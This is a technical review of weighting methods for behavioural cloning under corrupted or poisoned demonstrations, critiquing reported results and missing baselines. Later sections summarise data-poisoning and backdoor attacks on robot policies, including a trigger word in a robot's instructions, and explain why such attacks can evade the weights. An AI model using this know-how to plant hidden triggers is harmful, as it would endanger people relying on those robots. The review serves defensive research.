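| Next states | Stable | Loses 40–50% at α = 1 | BCQ loses 60% at high α |
| Rewards | Keeps 80–90% in HalfCheetah and Ant | "Less affected" | BRAC falls below −1,000 in Ant and Walker2d |

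Weighted BC kept over 80% of its clean performance up to α = 0.6 under every kind of corruption. It beat the best of the three baselines in over 93% of combinations. The gains were largest for corrupted actions, averaging 122%.

Density-ratio weighted behavioural cloning did 3 to 7% worse than the best baseline when a small share of the Ant or HalfCheetah trajectories had noisy states. Pandian and Baheri suggest that estimating the weights lowers performance somewhat when there is little corruption to remove. With only five seeds, differences this small could also be due to chance.

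Weighted BC adds little computation. In the first version of the paper, training on Ant took 0.75 hours with Weighted BC and 0.72 hours with plain BC, an increase of 4%. BCQ took 21% longer than plain BC, and BRAC took 94% longer.

### When no clean trajectory is left

At α = 1, every trajectory that the policy trains on is corrupted. The reference set can't make up for this, because Pandian and Baheri use it only to compute the weights. If the discriminator rejects every corrupted trajectory, all the weights equal the floor and training is equivalent to plain BC, so the two methods should earn about the same return. In HalfCheetah with corrupted actions, however, Weighted BC earned more than 10,000 and plain BC about 2,500.

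Unequal weights would not explain the gap either. HalfCheetah's actions lie between −1 and 1, so if the "typical action range" is the width of that interval, 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6. Pandian and Baheri clip the noisy actions to the same interval, so more than half of the recorded actions would be exactly −1 or 1. On average, an action of 0.8 would become 0.36 and an action of 0.2 would become 0.09.

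Clipping thus turns noise that would otherwise average out into a consistent error. A policy that predicts the average action outputs actions less than half as strong as the original policy's, which is a good reason to expect plain BC to do badly. But the same noise affects every trajectory, so the average action stays about as weak however the trajectories are weighted.

Walker2d with noisy states shows a similar gap at α = 1, with returns of at least 6,000 for Weighted BC and 4,500 for plain BC. The size of plain BC's loss is again surprising, because in a linear model with a single state feature, noise of 0.05 standard deviations would flatten the fitted relationship by only 0.25%. The effect can be larger when features are strongly correlated, as a robot's joint angles and speeds often are, but it should still be about equal for both methods.

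A detail the paper omits may explain these gaps. Reference trajectories might have been included in policy training, or some training trajectories might have stayed clean at a nominal α of 1. The two policies might also have differed in training time or other settings. Any of these could also affect the results at lower α, so the gains there do not yet reliably measure what the weights contribute.

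### Returns higher than the data should allow

A HalfCheetah return of 10,000 is a score of about 83 on D4RL's scale. The average run in the medium dataset scores 41 and the best scores 45. Methods trained on the uncorrupted dataset score close to these runs. Fu and colleagues report returns of 4,196 for BC, 4,768 for BCQ and up to 5,474 for BRAC. The documentation of robomimic, a robot-learning library, lists four offline RL methods with returns between 5,379 and 5,664. To reach 10,000, a policy cloned from corrupted copies of these runs would need a return almost twice that of the best original run.

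The Walker2d returns are even higher relative to the benchmark. A return of 6,000 to 6,500 corresponds to a score of 131 to 142, well above the reference expert's. According to *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), the best run in D4RL's separate expert dataset earned 5,012.

If the policy had been trained on expert reference runs, that could explain the HalfCheetah result, since D4RL's expert runs average 10,656 for that robot, but not the Walker2d result, where the returns exceed those of every expert run. Plain BC, which has no reference set, also starts at 6,500 on Walker2d.

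A different dataset is a more likely explanation. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer collection that also has "medium" datasets for these robots. Its experts earn 1.34 times D4RL's reference return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. BC trained on the medium data scored 95 on HalfCheetah and 91 on Walker2d on Minari's own scale, equivalent to returns of roughly 15,500 and 6,200.

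The Walker2d figure matches the one in the poisoning experiments. For HalfCheetah, Weighted BC would keep about 65% of its clean return if it fell from 15,500 to 10,000, and plain BC would keep 16% if it fell to 2,500. Both fit the retention rates that Pandian and Baheri report. But they name only D4RL, so their use of the newer datasets is a conjecture, and it requires those datasets to have been available in 2025. It also would not explain the gap at α = 1.

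BRAC's returns of below −1,000 are also puzzling, because a Walker2d run ends when the robot falls, so failed policies usually score near zero. The lowest BRAC return on Walker2d in Fu and colleagues' results is −11.5. Scoring the policies with the inverted rewards could produce large negative returns, but Pandian and Baheri say they evaluated every method in clean environments.

### Corruption that plain BC should not notice

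BC ignores rewards, so when only the rewards are corrupted, plain BC should earn the same return as on clean data at every α. Weighted BC can then do better only if weighting also helps on clean data. Yet if weighted BC beat the best baseline in over 93% of the 80 combinations, it failed to do so in at most five, so it must have beaten plain BC in at least 15 of the 20 combinations with corrupted rewards.

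This could legitimately happen if the reference runs came from a more skilled policy, because the weights would then favour the better runs in the medium data. There is much more room for such an improvement on Hopper, where the best run earned more than twice the average, than on HalfCheetah, where the best run earned only 11% more than the average.

The newer datasets suggest that the benefit of favouring better runs would be small. Younis and colleagues trained BC on only the 10% of runs with the highest returns, and its scores on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d stayed within one point of ordinary BC's. Any such benefit would also be unrelated to removing corruption. Running both methods at α = 0 would measure it directly.

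Shuffled next states are harder to explain, because the results don't fit either way of storing the data:

| Storage | Expected for plain BC at α = 1 | Expected for Weighted BC at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Next states kept separately | No loss | No loss |
| Each next state reused as the following state | Loss from mismatched states and actions | About the same loss |
| Reported | Loss of 40–50% | Stable |

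In the second case, the later part of every trajectory is corrupted. A single weight per trajectory cannot keep the intact early part and remove the rest, so the performance of Weighted BC should drop as well.

### Figures that disagree with one another

Pandian and Baheri summarise plain BC's retention, the share of its clean performance that it keeps, as roughly 1 − 0.8α. They also report that plain BC drops below 50% at about α = 0.4, but the formula gives 68% at that point and does not fall to 50% until α = 0.625.

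At α = 1, the formula gives a retention of 20% of the clean return. But plain BC retains 69% on Walker2d, where its return falls from 6,500 to 4,500, and 50–60% with shuffled next states. The formula may describe only corrupted actions, although the paper applies it to plain BC in general. If it holds for HalfCheetah's corrupted actions, a return of 2,500 at α = 1 implies a clean return of 12,500, which is again above D4RL's expert reference.

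The largest gain is also unclear. Pandian and Baheri report a gain of up to 200% over the best baseline. But in HalfCheetah with corrupted actions, the best baseline's return was about 2,500 and their method's was above 10,000, a gain of at least 300%. Their heat map of gains may use a colour scale that stops at 200%, which could explain the difference.

### What the baselines can show

BCQ and BRAC learn from rewards, so corrupted rewards can affect them but not BC. BRAC is also erratic on clean data. Fu and colleagues found that on a Hopper dataset mixing medium and expert runs, plain BC scored 112 while both versions of BRAC scored below 2. BRAC's failure on Walker2d after mild state noise may therefore be due more to the algorithm than to the corruption.

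The most important missing baseline is reference-only BC. Its return does not depend on α, so it would be a horizontal line in every plot, and Weighted BC would be worth using only where its return is above that line. At α = 1, the reference runs are the only clean data, so reference-only BC is the obvious method.

Four other comparisons would help to separate the effect of the weights from other differences:

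| Missing comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| DWBC | Whether the new method improves on the closest earlier one |
| ISW-BC | Whether weighting whole trajectories works better than weighting single steps |
| Median-of-means BC | Whether a defence without a reference set does as well |
| Corruption-robust offline RL | Whether a reward-based method designed for bad data does better than BCQ and BRAC |

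The experiments omit DWBC, the method of Xu and colleagues, even though Pandian and Baheri describe it as the most closely related approach. Median-of-means BC divides the demonstrations into groups and uses the median of the groups' losses, so a minority of bad groups cannot dominate training.

Training BC on only the uncorrupted trajectories in each training set would also show how well a perfect filter would work, although no engineer could do this in practice. At α = 0.8, for example, such a filter would keep a fifth of the trajectories. If Weighted BC earned a lower return than BC trained on that fifth, the difference would show how much return was lost to imperfect weights.

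### Missing tests of the method itself

Pandian and Baheri tested only one size of reference set, which for HalfCheetah may be about 200 runs. Repeating the experiment with 10 and 50 runs would show whether the method still works when the reference set is small.

The experiments also used a single cap, C = 2. Three of the five contamination levels are above 0.5, where this cap is lower than the largest correct weight. Raising C to 5 at α = 0.8 would show whether the cap worsens the policy in practice or mainly protects it from the discriminator's mistakes.

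The paper gives no measure of the discriminator's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the weights separate clean trajectories from corrupted ones. The average weight of each group would be enough to show this, and is easy to report because the experimenters know which trajectories they corrupted. A useful control is to shuffle the weights among the trajectories and train again. If the policy performs just as well, the improvement must come from something other than which trajectories get the higher weights.

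The paper links to no code and names no journal or conference. Without the code, other researchers can't check which dataset the experiments used, what the policy trained on or how the discriminator received whole trajectories. A replication could begin with HalfCheetah at α = 1 and corrupted actions, and give every trajectory the same weight. Weighted BC is then plain BC with a rescaled loss, so a large gap between their results would point to a difference in the training code or settings. For the full experiment, Fu and colleagues recommend choosing settings on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, then reporting final results on Hopper and Ant without further tuning.

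## Results with random action labels and mixed-quality data

The tests of the earlier weighting methods include reference-only BC, the baseline missing from the 2025 poisoning experiments. Most of these tests use low-quality data, in which a poor policy took the recorded actions, and few use corrupted data, in which the recorded actions differ from those the demonstrator took. Success on low-quality data doesn't guarantee success on corrupted data, because wrong actions harm BC mainly in states that the expert visits. Corrupted labels put wrong actions in those states, whereas a poor policy often drifts to others.

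### Random labels on expert runs

Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of corrupted labels, the noisy-expert test. It used the same four simulated robots and the same mix of data as their experiment on the gradient penalty: one reference run, ten clean expert runs and five runs with random actions between −1 and 1. The corrupted share of all 16 runs was therefore 31%. The average returns over five seeds were:

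| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-only BC | 1,759 | 931 | 2,468 | 1,738 | 38% |
| Pooled BC | 3,259 | 5,561 | 558 | 518 | 35% |
| DemoDICE | 2,523 | 6,020 | 1,990 | 1,685 | 49% |
| DWBC | 3,270 | 5,688 | 3,317 | 1,985 | 62% |
| ISW-BC | 3,075 | 9,284 | 2,624 | 2,859 | 69% |
| Expert | 5,229 | 11,115 | 3,589 | 5,082 | 100% |

ISW-BC's average score is 31 points higher than reference-only BC's, but about 60% of the gain comes from HalfCheetah, where the return rose tenfold. On Hopper, the gain of 156 is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. On Ant, ISW-BC did slightly worse than pooled BC, but this difference is also within the variation between seeds. DWBC beat ISW-BC on two of the four robots, so ISW-BC's higher average is weak evidence that it is the better method in general.

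Pooled BC beat reference-only BC on Ant and HalfCheetah, despite the random labels, but did much worse on Hopper and Walker2d. (A footnote in the paper lists Ant and Walker as the robots on which pooling helped, which contradicts its results.) The random labels average zero, so a policy that predicts the average action would output only about 11/16, or 69%, of the expert's action in the expert's states. HalfCheetah can still run with weaker actions, only more slowly. Hopper and Walker2d have to keep their balance, which probably explains why pooling did so badly there.

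### The theory of random labels

The bounds described earlier for a faulty recorder come from an appendix to the same paper. The lasting term in the bound for pooled BC follows from a short calculation.

Suppose a share α of the pooled runs has random labels and there are |A| possible actions. A random label matches the expert's action by chance with probability 1/|A|. A policy that reproduces the pooled frequencies therefore departs from the expert's action at a given step with probability

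α(1 − 1/|A|)

With six actions and α = 0.2, the chance of departing from the expert's action at each step is 17%. Each departure can reduce the total reward by up to H, the length of the run. Since a departure can happen at any of the H steps, the lasting term is about 0.17H².

ISW-BC's bound depends on the number of intact runs. The noisy-expert test has 11, one trusted and ten untrusted, so in theory ISW-BC should do about as well as BC trained on 11 intact runs, assuming the discriminator's features separate right actions from wrong ones.

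The appendix contains two theorems and no experiments. Li and colleagues motivate it with an adversary who deliberately corrupts recordings, but the adversary in their model cannot choose which actions to insert or where. Uniformly random labels model a fault better than an attack. An attacker who inserted the same wrong action at every critical moment would create a consistent pattern, which neither the theorems nor the noisy-expert test covers.

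### Wrong labels compared with poor runs

Li and colleagues also tested two kinds of low-quality data on the same robots, again with one reference run. One dataset combined ten clean expert runs with ten runs by a policy that acted at random. The other, called full replay, was the training history of the expert itself, with more than 1,000 runs. That agent learned quickly, so a large part of its history is close to expert level. They then repeated the full-replay and random-label tests on five Atari games. The average scores, in per cent, were:

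| Method | Robots, full replay | Robots, 10 expert + 10 random-policy runs | Robots, random labels | Atari, full replay | Atari, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-only BC | 38 | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Pooled BC | 92 | 51 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
| DemoDICE | 94 | 83 | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| DWBC | 44 | 59 | 62 | 7 | 16 |
| ISW-BC | 94 | 88 | 69 | 50 | 36 |

On full-replay data, ISW-BC barely beats pooled BC. The extra runs are good enough to use as they are, so training a discriminator adds little. An engineer whose untrusted data comes from competent demonstrators should therefore try pooled BC first.

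The middle columns allow a more direct comparison, because both datasets contain the same number of clean runs. A perfect filter would leave 11 clean runs in each, so the average scores should be about the same. ISW-BC scored 88 with the random-policy runs and 69 with the random labels, even though the second dataset had only half as many bad runs. Most of the 19-point difference is probably due to imperfect weights. A random policy soon reaches states that look nothing like the expert's, so a discriminator can recognise its runs from the states alone. When random labels are attached to expert states, the discriminator has to detect the bad runs from the actions.

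HalfCheetah is the exception. ISW-BC did slightly better there with random labels than with random-policy runs, and pooled BC returned 5,561 with random labels and −14 with random-policy runs. A HalfCheetah run never ends early, so the ten random-policy runs supplied almost half of the training steps. They also probably stayed near the starting posture, where every test run begins. A policy that averaged their actions would hardly move, and a motionless HalfCheetah earns a return near zero.

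Hopper shows the opposite effect, because it soon falls under a random policy. In the D4RL data that Xu and colleagues used, a random Hopper run lasts about 22 steps. If Li and colleagues' runs were similar, ten of them would make up only 2% of the training steps. The same share of bad runs can thus mean very different shares of bad steps. Pooled BC did almost as well as the expert on Hopper (3,401 against 3,589). Step counts do not fully explain the results, however, because pooling did worse than reference-only BC on Walker2d, where random runs are just as short.

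### Image input in games and photographs

The Atari tests are harder because the policy sees only screen images. Li and colleagues took the reference frames from the end of a game-playing agent's training, and four untrusted blocks of the same size from slightly earlier. (The main text puts the reference set at 50,000 frames and the appendix at 400,000.) For the random-label version, they randomised the actions in one untrusted block, a fifth of the pooled frames.

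ISW-BC beat reference-only BC in all five games, but only by 5 to 10% in raw score. The full-replay results suggest that it could have done better. With correct labels, the extra frames raised the average score from 32 to 50. With a quarter of those labels randomised, ISW-BC reached only 36. One reason may be that it kept all weights between 0.2 and 5, so even frames with random labels had some influence.

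Li and colleagues also chose the lower limit on the weights and the depth of the discriminator separately for the two kinds of data. An engineer who doesn't know how the data is corrupted couldn't do this. DWBC's very low Atari scores may also be misleading, because no public Atari version existed and Li and colleagues had to adapt the method themselves.

Their last experiment used photographs and drawings of ten kinds of object. Images in one style served as the reference set, and images in five other styles served as the untrusted data. ISW-BC classified 85.2% of test images correctly, compared with 84.1% for reference-only BC and 83.6% for pooled BC. All the labels were correct, so the experiment tested a mismatch between data sources rather than corruption.

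### How DWBC and DemoDICE choose their weights

DWBC uses the current discriminator to weight the training samples at each policy step, and updates the discriminator after every 100 policy steps. The discriminator also receives the policy's log-probability for the recorded action, so a better policy is meant to help it recognise expert actions and, in turn, give the policy cleaner data.

Xu and colleagues derive the weights by having the policy make the discriminator's task harder, so that the discriminator learns to handle difficult cases. With their settings, a reference sample has the weight 7.5 − 0.5 / (d(1 − d)), while an untrusted sample has the weight 1 / (1 − d) given earlier. The loss is the sum of the separate averages over the two sets, so a small reference set counts as much as a large one.

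In the disjoint two-action case, suppose the discriminator gives A the highest output, 0.9, and B the lowest, 0.1. Reference samples then have weight 1.94, untrusted samples of A have weight 10 and untrusted samples of B have weight 1.11. When α is 0.4, the total weight is 0.6 × 10 + 1.94 = 7.94 for A and 0.4 × 1.11 = 0.44 for B. With these weights, the policy chooses A with probability 0.95, compared with 0.9996 for the clipped ratio d/(1 − d) that Pandian and Baheri use.

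With α at 0.99, DWBC's policy would still choose A with probability 0.65, but almost entirely because of the reference set. Untrusted examples of A would account for only 3% of the total weight. Without the reference term, the probability of A would fall to 0.08.

Li and colleagues object that DWBC's weights are not density ratios, so they may fail to recover the expert's policy even with unlimited data. The example supports this objection, since more samples would not move the 0.95 any closer to 1. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, because DWBC beat ISW-BC on two robots in the noisy-expert test.

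They make a similar objection to DemoDICE, which also weights single state-action pairs. DemoDICE looks for a distribution of states and actions that is close to the expert's without being too far from the pooled data, then weights each sample by how common it is in that distribution. Staying near the pooled data makes training more stable, but it pulls the target towards whatever the pool contains. This does little harm when the pool is good, but it may partly explain why DemoDICE scored 20 points lower than ISW-BC in the noisy-expert test.

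### DWBC on 36 datasets

Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on 36 datasets. Twenty-four were the mixtures of expert and much poorer runs described earlier, half for the four robots and half for the robot hand. The other twelve came from the training histories of partly trained agents. Xu and colleagues report that DWBC had the best score on 27 datasets, but their table shows 26, including one tie.

DWBC beat reference-only BC on 33 of the 36 datasets and pooled BC on 33. The exceptions, with scores on D4RL's scale, were:

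| Dataset | Reference runs | Reference-only BC | Pooled BC | DWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, training history | 21 | 68.4 | 21.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, opening a door | 70 | 31.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Robot hand, hammering | 10 | 18.5 | 0.2 | 14.2 |
| Ant, random runs | 1 | 11.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 2 | 25.2 | 36.8 | 29.0 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 1 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 27.8 |

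Only the two HalfCheetah differences are clearly larger than the variation between seeds. They fit the full-replay pattern, in which the untrusted runs are good enough that down-weighting them wastes useful data. ORIL, which learns a reward from the demonstrations and then applies offline reinforcement learning, did best on four other datasets. It took more than seven times as long to train as plain BC, while DWBC took only slightly longer than BC.

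Engineers can also use DWBC's discriminator to compare policies. Because it takes the policy's log-probability as an input, they can substitute the log-probability from a different policy and average the output over reference samples. Xu and colleagues compared nine trained policies on each of three tasks, and the averages ranked almost every pair correctly. This could help engineers choose between policies without running them on a real machine.

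All 36 datasets contain low-quality runs with correct labels. The evidence that DWBC also copes with wrong labels comes from Li and colleagues' noisy-expert test, where it scored 62.

### What happens when there are no good runs to find

If a weighting method works by finding good runs in the untrusted data, its advantage should disappear when there are none. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, tested this while introducing a method called ROIDA. They used four robots and four robot-hand tasks, each with 1,000 low-quality runs. To these they added no expert runs, a few (three for the robots, 30 for the hand) or slightly more (five and 50). The reference sets stayed fixed at five and 50 runs. Averaging their published scores over the eight tasks gives:

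| Method | No hidden expert runs | 3 or 30 | 5 or 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-only BC | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Pooled BC | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DWBC | 58 | 67 | 71 |
| ROIDA | 71 | 73 | 76 |

DWBC beat reference-only BC on all eight tasks even when there were no expert runs to find. The margin on the four robots was only about 3 points on average, which could be chance or a side effect of the training settings. On the hand tasks it was about 6 points, perhaps because the low-quality runs there contain some useful movements. About three quarters of DWBC's total gain of 18 points appeared only after Ghosh and colleagues added expert runs, so most of the gain seems to come from finding those runs.

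The first column corresponds to α = 1 in the poisoning experiments. DWBC can still perform reasonably there because, unlike Weighted BC, it also trains its policy on the reference set.

ROIDA does better when good runs are scarce because it also uses the poor ones. It scores each untrusted sample as log(d/(1 − d)), where d is the discriminator's output, and the scores lie between −2.2 and 2.2. Samples that score above 1 enter a weighted BC loss, with the score as their weight. ROIDA also uses the scores as rewards in temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-term value of an action from its reward and the value of the next state. This steers the policy from unfamiliar states towards those the expert visits.

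ROIDA had the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and data. Without the weighted BC loss, its average on Hopper fell from 87 to 67, so both that loss and temporal-difference learning matter. But temporal-difference learning relies on the recorded next states, which BC ignores, so shuffled transitions could damage ROIDA without affecting BC. Ghosh and colleagues tested only low-quality data, not shuffled transitions.

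### Using actions that lead back to the expert's route

Density-ratio weights favour samples that resemble the reference set, so with only one reference run they may discard demonstrations of how to get back to the expert's route from elsewhere. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* makes the related objection that Li and colleagues' theory assumes the available data covers everything the expert does, which is true of few real tasks.

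*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes ILID, which selects actions by where they lead. A discriminator trained on states alone identifies the points where an untrusted run reaches a state like the expert's. ILID selects the steps just before each of these points, even if they look unusual. To avoid conflicting instructions, it uses the selected actions only in states that the expert did not visit. Elsewhere it uses the same density-ratio weights as ISW-BC.

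They compared the methods on 21 simulated tasks, seven of them with image input. Each task had 1,000 low-quality runs and between one and 25 expert runs. The averages of their published scores are:

| Tasks | Reference-only BC | Pooled BC | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four robots, numerical states | 2.2 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 38.2 | 55.6 |
| Ten hand, maze and kitchen tasks | 5.2 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 47.2 |
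| Seven tasks with image input | 18.3 | 16.8 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 51.5 |

ILID had the best score on 20 tasks. Density-ratio weighting gave disappointing results outside the four robots. With image input, ISW-BC averaged only about 5 points more than reference-only BC and did worse than it on two of the seven tasks. On the hand, maze and kitchen tasks, ISW-BC gained almost nothing. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being long and demanding precision, so that a policy confined to the expert's states cannot recover from its mistakes.

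ILID assumes that the recorded action caused the recorded next state, which is true when the demonstrator is poor but not when the recorder logs the wrong actions. If a run returns to the expert's route but its recorded actions are random, ILID would select those actions as good examples of how to return. Its large advantage on low-quality data may therefore not extend to data with corrupted labels. Running ILID on the noisy-expert data would be a simple way to test this.

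### Newer methods and real robots

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) changes the discriminator's training objective. An inner loop updates the policy with the current weights, and an outer loop then adjusts the discriminator to reduce the remaining difference between the policy and the expert. Separating the two datasets by background or lighting therefore helps meet this objective only if the resulting weights also improve the policy. The expert data still supplies the target, so a very small reference set remains a weakness.

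The tests of DWBC, ISW-BC, ILID and ROIDA described above all used simulators, games or image datasets. Recent work on real robots often takes its weights from other sources. *SARM* (2025) notes that earlier forms of weighted BC, based on offline reinforcement learning, lacked validation on long real-world tasks with camera input. Its method uses a pretrained model to estimate progress from images, and gives more weight to actions followed by progress.

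*TOPReward* (2026) compares weighted BC with plain BC on six real-robot tasks. The researchers started from a policy pretrained on 200 hours of data from the same type of robot arm and collected 50 demonstrations per task, some of them possibly noisy or poor. They weighted each action by the progress that a reward model detected in the recording. Over ten trials per task, the weighted policy completed more subtasks than plain BC on all six tasks. This is good evidence that weighting the BC loss can help on real hardware, but only indirect evidence for density ratios, because the weights measure progress on the task rather than similarity to a reference set.

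Progress-based weights can also target mistakes within a run, which a single weight per trajectory cannot do. The method in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) learns from moments when a demonstrator fails and tries again, and reduces the weight of the failed segment while keeping the rest. Like ILID, progress-based methods assign weights based on what happened in a recording, so they have the same difficulty with false labels. If the robot moved correctly but the recorder stored the wrong actions, the video would show good progress and the wrong actions would receive high weights.

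*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) replaces the reference set with trials of the trained policy. The robot attempts the task, someone marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the method uses the results to remove poor demonstrations. This avoids relying on a person's judgement of which demonstrations are good, which may not suit the robot. But it requires running a policy trained on unchecked data, which may be unsafe if some of that data is poisoned.

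## Corruption the weights miss and clean behaviour they discard

Density-ratio weights can fail by giving corrupted data too much influence or clean data too little. Pandian and Baheri's experiments give little evidence on either failure, because they used only random noise, shuffled next states and inverted rewards. The table shows which failures follow from the mathematics of the weights and which are only expected. Its last column lists related experiments on other methods.

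| Error | Cause | Density-ratio weighting | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed corruption | Small, consistent changes | Expected | Shown by experiment for data filters |
| Missed corruption | A few wrong steps in every run | Shown by theory for whole-run weights | Shown by experiment for data filters |
| Missed corruption | Behaviour tied to a rare trigger | Shown by theory for a table policy and a weight floor | Shown by experiment for plain BC |
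| Missed corruption | Corrupted reference set | Shown by theory | Shown by experiment for image classifiers |
| Discarded clean behaviour | Tasks or operators that the reference set lacks | Shown by theory | Shown by experiment for image classifiers |
| Discarded clean behaviour | Too few recoveries from mistakes in the reference set | Low weight shown by theory, harm to the policy expected | Related loss shown by experiment for one quality score |

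### Why random noise is the easy case

If clean drivers' steering commands vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 unit, adding random noise of the same size doubles the average squared deviation to 2. Over 100 independent steps, a threshold on that average would classify about 99% of runs correctly. The action noise in the 2025 experiments was 0.8 times the action range, which is larger than any spread clean actions could have.

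A small constant offset is much harder to detect. If corrupted runs steer 0.1 units too far to the left, even the best possible classifier would be right only 52% of the time from a single step. It would be right 69% of the time from 100 independent steps, and 94% from 1,000. A real discriminator would do worse, because it also has to learn the direction of the offset from a limited number of reference runs.

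Missing the offset also does more harm than missing the noise, because zero-mean noise averages out as the data grows. With α at 0.4, the offset shifts the average command of a policy cloned without weights by 0.04 units, however many runs the engineer collects.

An attacker can choose changes that a filter is unlikely to catch. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that remove unusual training samples. All the earlier attacks they tried failed against these filters, but attacks designed to evade them succeeded. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

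Koh and colleagues conclude that such filters suit independent errors, such as natural noise, but not samples that an attacker has coordinated. Their attacker knew the training procedure and the test data, and their filters had no trusted reference set, so density-ratio weights may be harder to evade. But Koh and colleagues also warn that testing a defence only against basic attacks can give a false sense of security, and this applies directly to the 2025 experiments.

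*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar result for models that predict a system's next state. The poisoned data stayed close to clean data and evaded the defences tested, none of which was adapted to the attack. This evidence is indirect, because the attack altered recorded next states, which behavioural cloning does not use.

### A few wrong steps in a good run

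Suppose 5 steps in every 1,000-step trajectory are wrong. The contamination fraction α is then 0.5% by step and 100% by trajectory. Weighted BC gives each trajectory a single weight, so it cannot separate the 5 bad steps from the 995 good ones. Since every trajectory has the same fault, the weights also don't favour any trajectory over another, and training amounts to plain BC.

The harm depends on where the wrong steps fall. If they are scattered at random, they make up about 0.5% of the labels in any situation and do little damage. If they all fall within the ten steps when a robot must keep hold of an object, half the labels for those steps are wrong. A policy that reproduced those frequencies would open the gripper with probability 0.5 at each of the ten steps and almost certainly drop the object.

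Weighting single steps could fix this in principle, because the exact weights at that moment are 2 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. In practice, a batch of 256 untrusted steps would contain only about one wrong step, so the discriminator would have few examples of wrong steps to learn from. Its average error would be only about 0.003 if it overlooked every wrong step, so a low average error does not rule out this failure.

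Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested local errors on a simulated robot that carries an object to a goal. In one dataset, 40% of the demonstrations had mild defects such as shaky actions or tremor. In another, 40% showed the gripper opening too early. Bedi ranked the demonstrations with seven quality scores and trained BC on the runs that each score rated highest. The AUC measures detection. It is the probability that a score rates a random defective run below a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two of the scores gave these results:

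| | Mild defects | Gripper opened too early |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, isolation forest | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| AUC, nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Success without filtering | 55% | 36% |
| Success with isolation forest | 71% | 35% |
| Success with nearest neighbours | Not reported | 48% |
| Success with clean data only | 72% | 63% |

The isolation forest, which flags unusual action statistics, worked well on the mild defects but was close to chance on the early release. The nearest-neighbour score also uses the states and detected both kinds of corruption, but it recovered less than half of the success lost to early release. The simulator was simple, and each result averages only three seeds. None of the seven scores was a density-ratio discriminator, so the experiment identifies an error worth testing for but does not measure how Weighted BC would handle it.

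Evidence on scoring smaller parts of a run is mixed. *SCIZOR* (2025) filters single state-action pairs and reports an average improvement of 15.4%. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) compares three strategies on three tasks and finds that scoring each phase separately was never the best and was the worst on two tasks. It attributes this to dilution of the useful signal. An engineer who weights short windows should check that the resulting policy beats one trained with whole-run weights.

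### Behaviour tied to a rare trigger

Planting a hidden trigger takes very little poisoned data. In their racing experiment, Kalra and colleagues put the coloured patch on 5% of the frames that showed acceleration, or 2.31% of the dataset. The trained policy accelerated in 96% of frames with the patch, compared with 31% without it. Its average reward in ordinary races was 839, compared with 841 for a policy trained without poisoning.

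The timing of the trigger also matters. With a budget of 100 triggered steps, triggering at random times reduced the average reward from 833 to 795, while triggering at critical moments reduced it to −4,732. A policy can therefore look safe in randomly timed tests and still fail badly when an attacker chooses the timing.

A trigger can be a visible patch, the starting position of a robot arm, as in *State Backdoor* (2026), or a word in the instruction given to the robot, as in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026). The robot in the second paper was trained on a dataset with a small number of poisoned episodes, and it performed its tasks normally until the word appeared.

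Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for a robot policy. The robot completed a different task the attacker chose in 86.4% of trials with the trigger present, and its proper task in 95.2% of trials without it. However, their attacker also controlled the training process, which an engineer can prevent by training the policy in-house. Two earlier attacks that relied on ordinary training with mixed data had average hijack rates between 8% and 18% at the same poisoning rate, depending on the model.

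Density-ratio weights can fail to remove a trigger even when the discriminator is perfect. Clean runs never contain the racing patch, so the exact weight of a patched frame is zero, but Weighted BC raises it to a minimum weight of 0.001. If a policy has a separate table entry for each state, any positive weight preserves the backdoor, because accelerating is the only action recorded in patched frames and so minimises the loss there.

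A neural network also applies what it learns from unpatched frames to patched ones, so giving patched frames a low weight may weaken the trigger. Deleting them would be safer, but the engineer has to find them first. Patched frames make up 2.31% of the data, so a 1,000-frame run contains about 23 on average. If the attacker spreads them evenly, no run is clean. A discriminator that scored single frames and missed every patched one would have an average error of about 0.012.

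The error bounds don't rule out a backdoor either, because they concern the policy's loss on clean demonstrations, none of which contains the trigger. A policy can have the lowest possible clean risk and still behave as the attacker intended when the trigger appears.

### When the reference set is corrupted

The weights reproduce the mixture of behaviour in the reference set, so a bad reference run can make the untrusted data more harmful. Suppose a planted behaviour appears in 1% of untrusted runs and in one of 50 reference runs (2%). Its ideal weight is 0.02/0.01 = 2, so weighting doubles its influence.

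In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how corrupted trusted data affects five defences for image classifiers. The one most like density-ratio weighting learns sample weights using 100 trusted images. Its accuracy was 91.2% when those images were clean and 81.8% when 20 of them had wrong labels, compared with 70.0% with no defence. A detector of poisoned images was much more fragile. It caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 trusted images were clean, but only 3% when one of them was poisoned.

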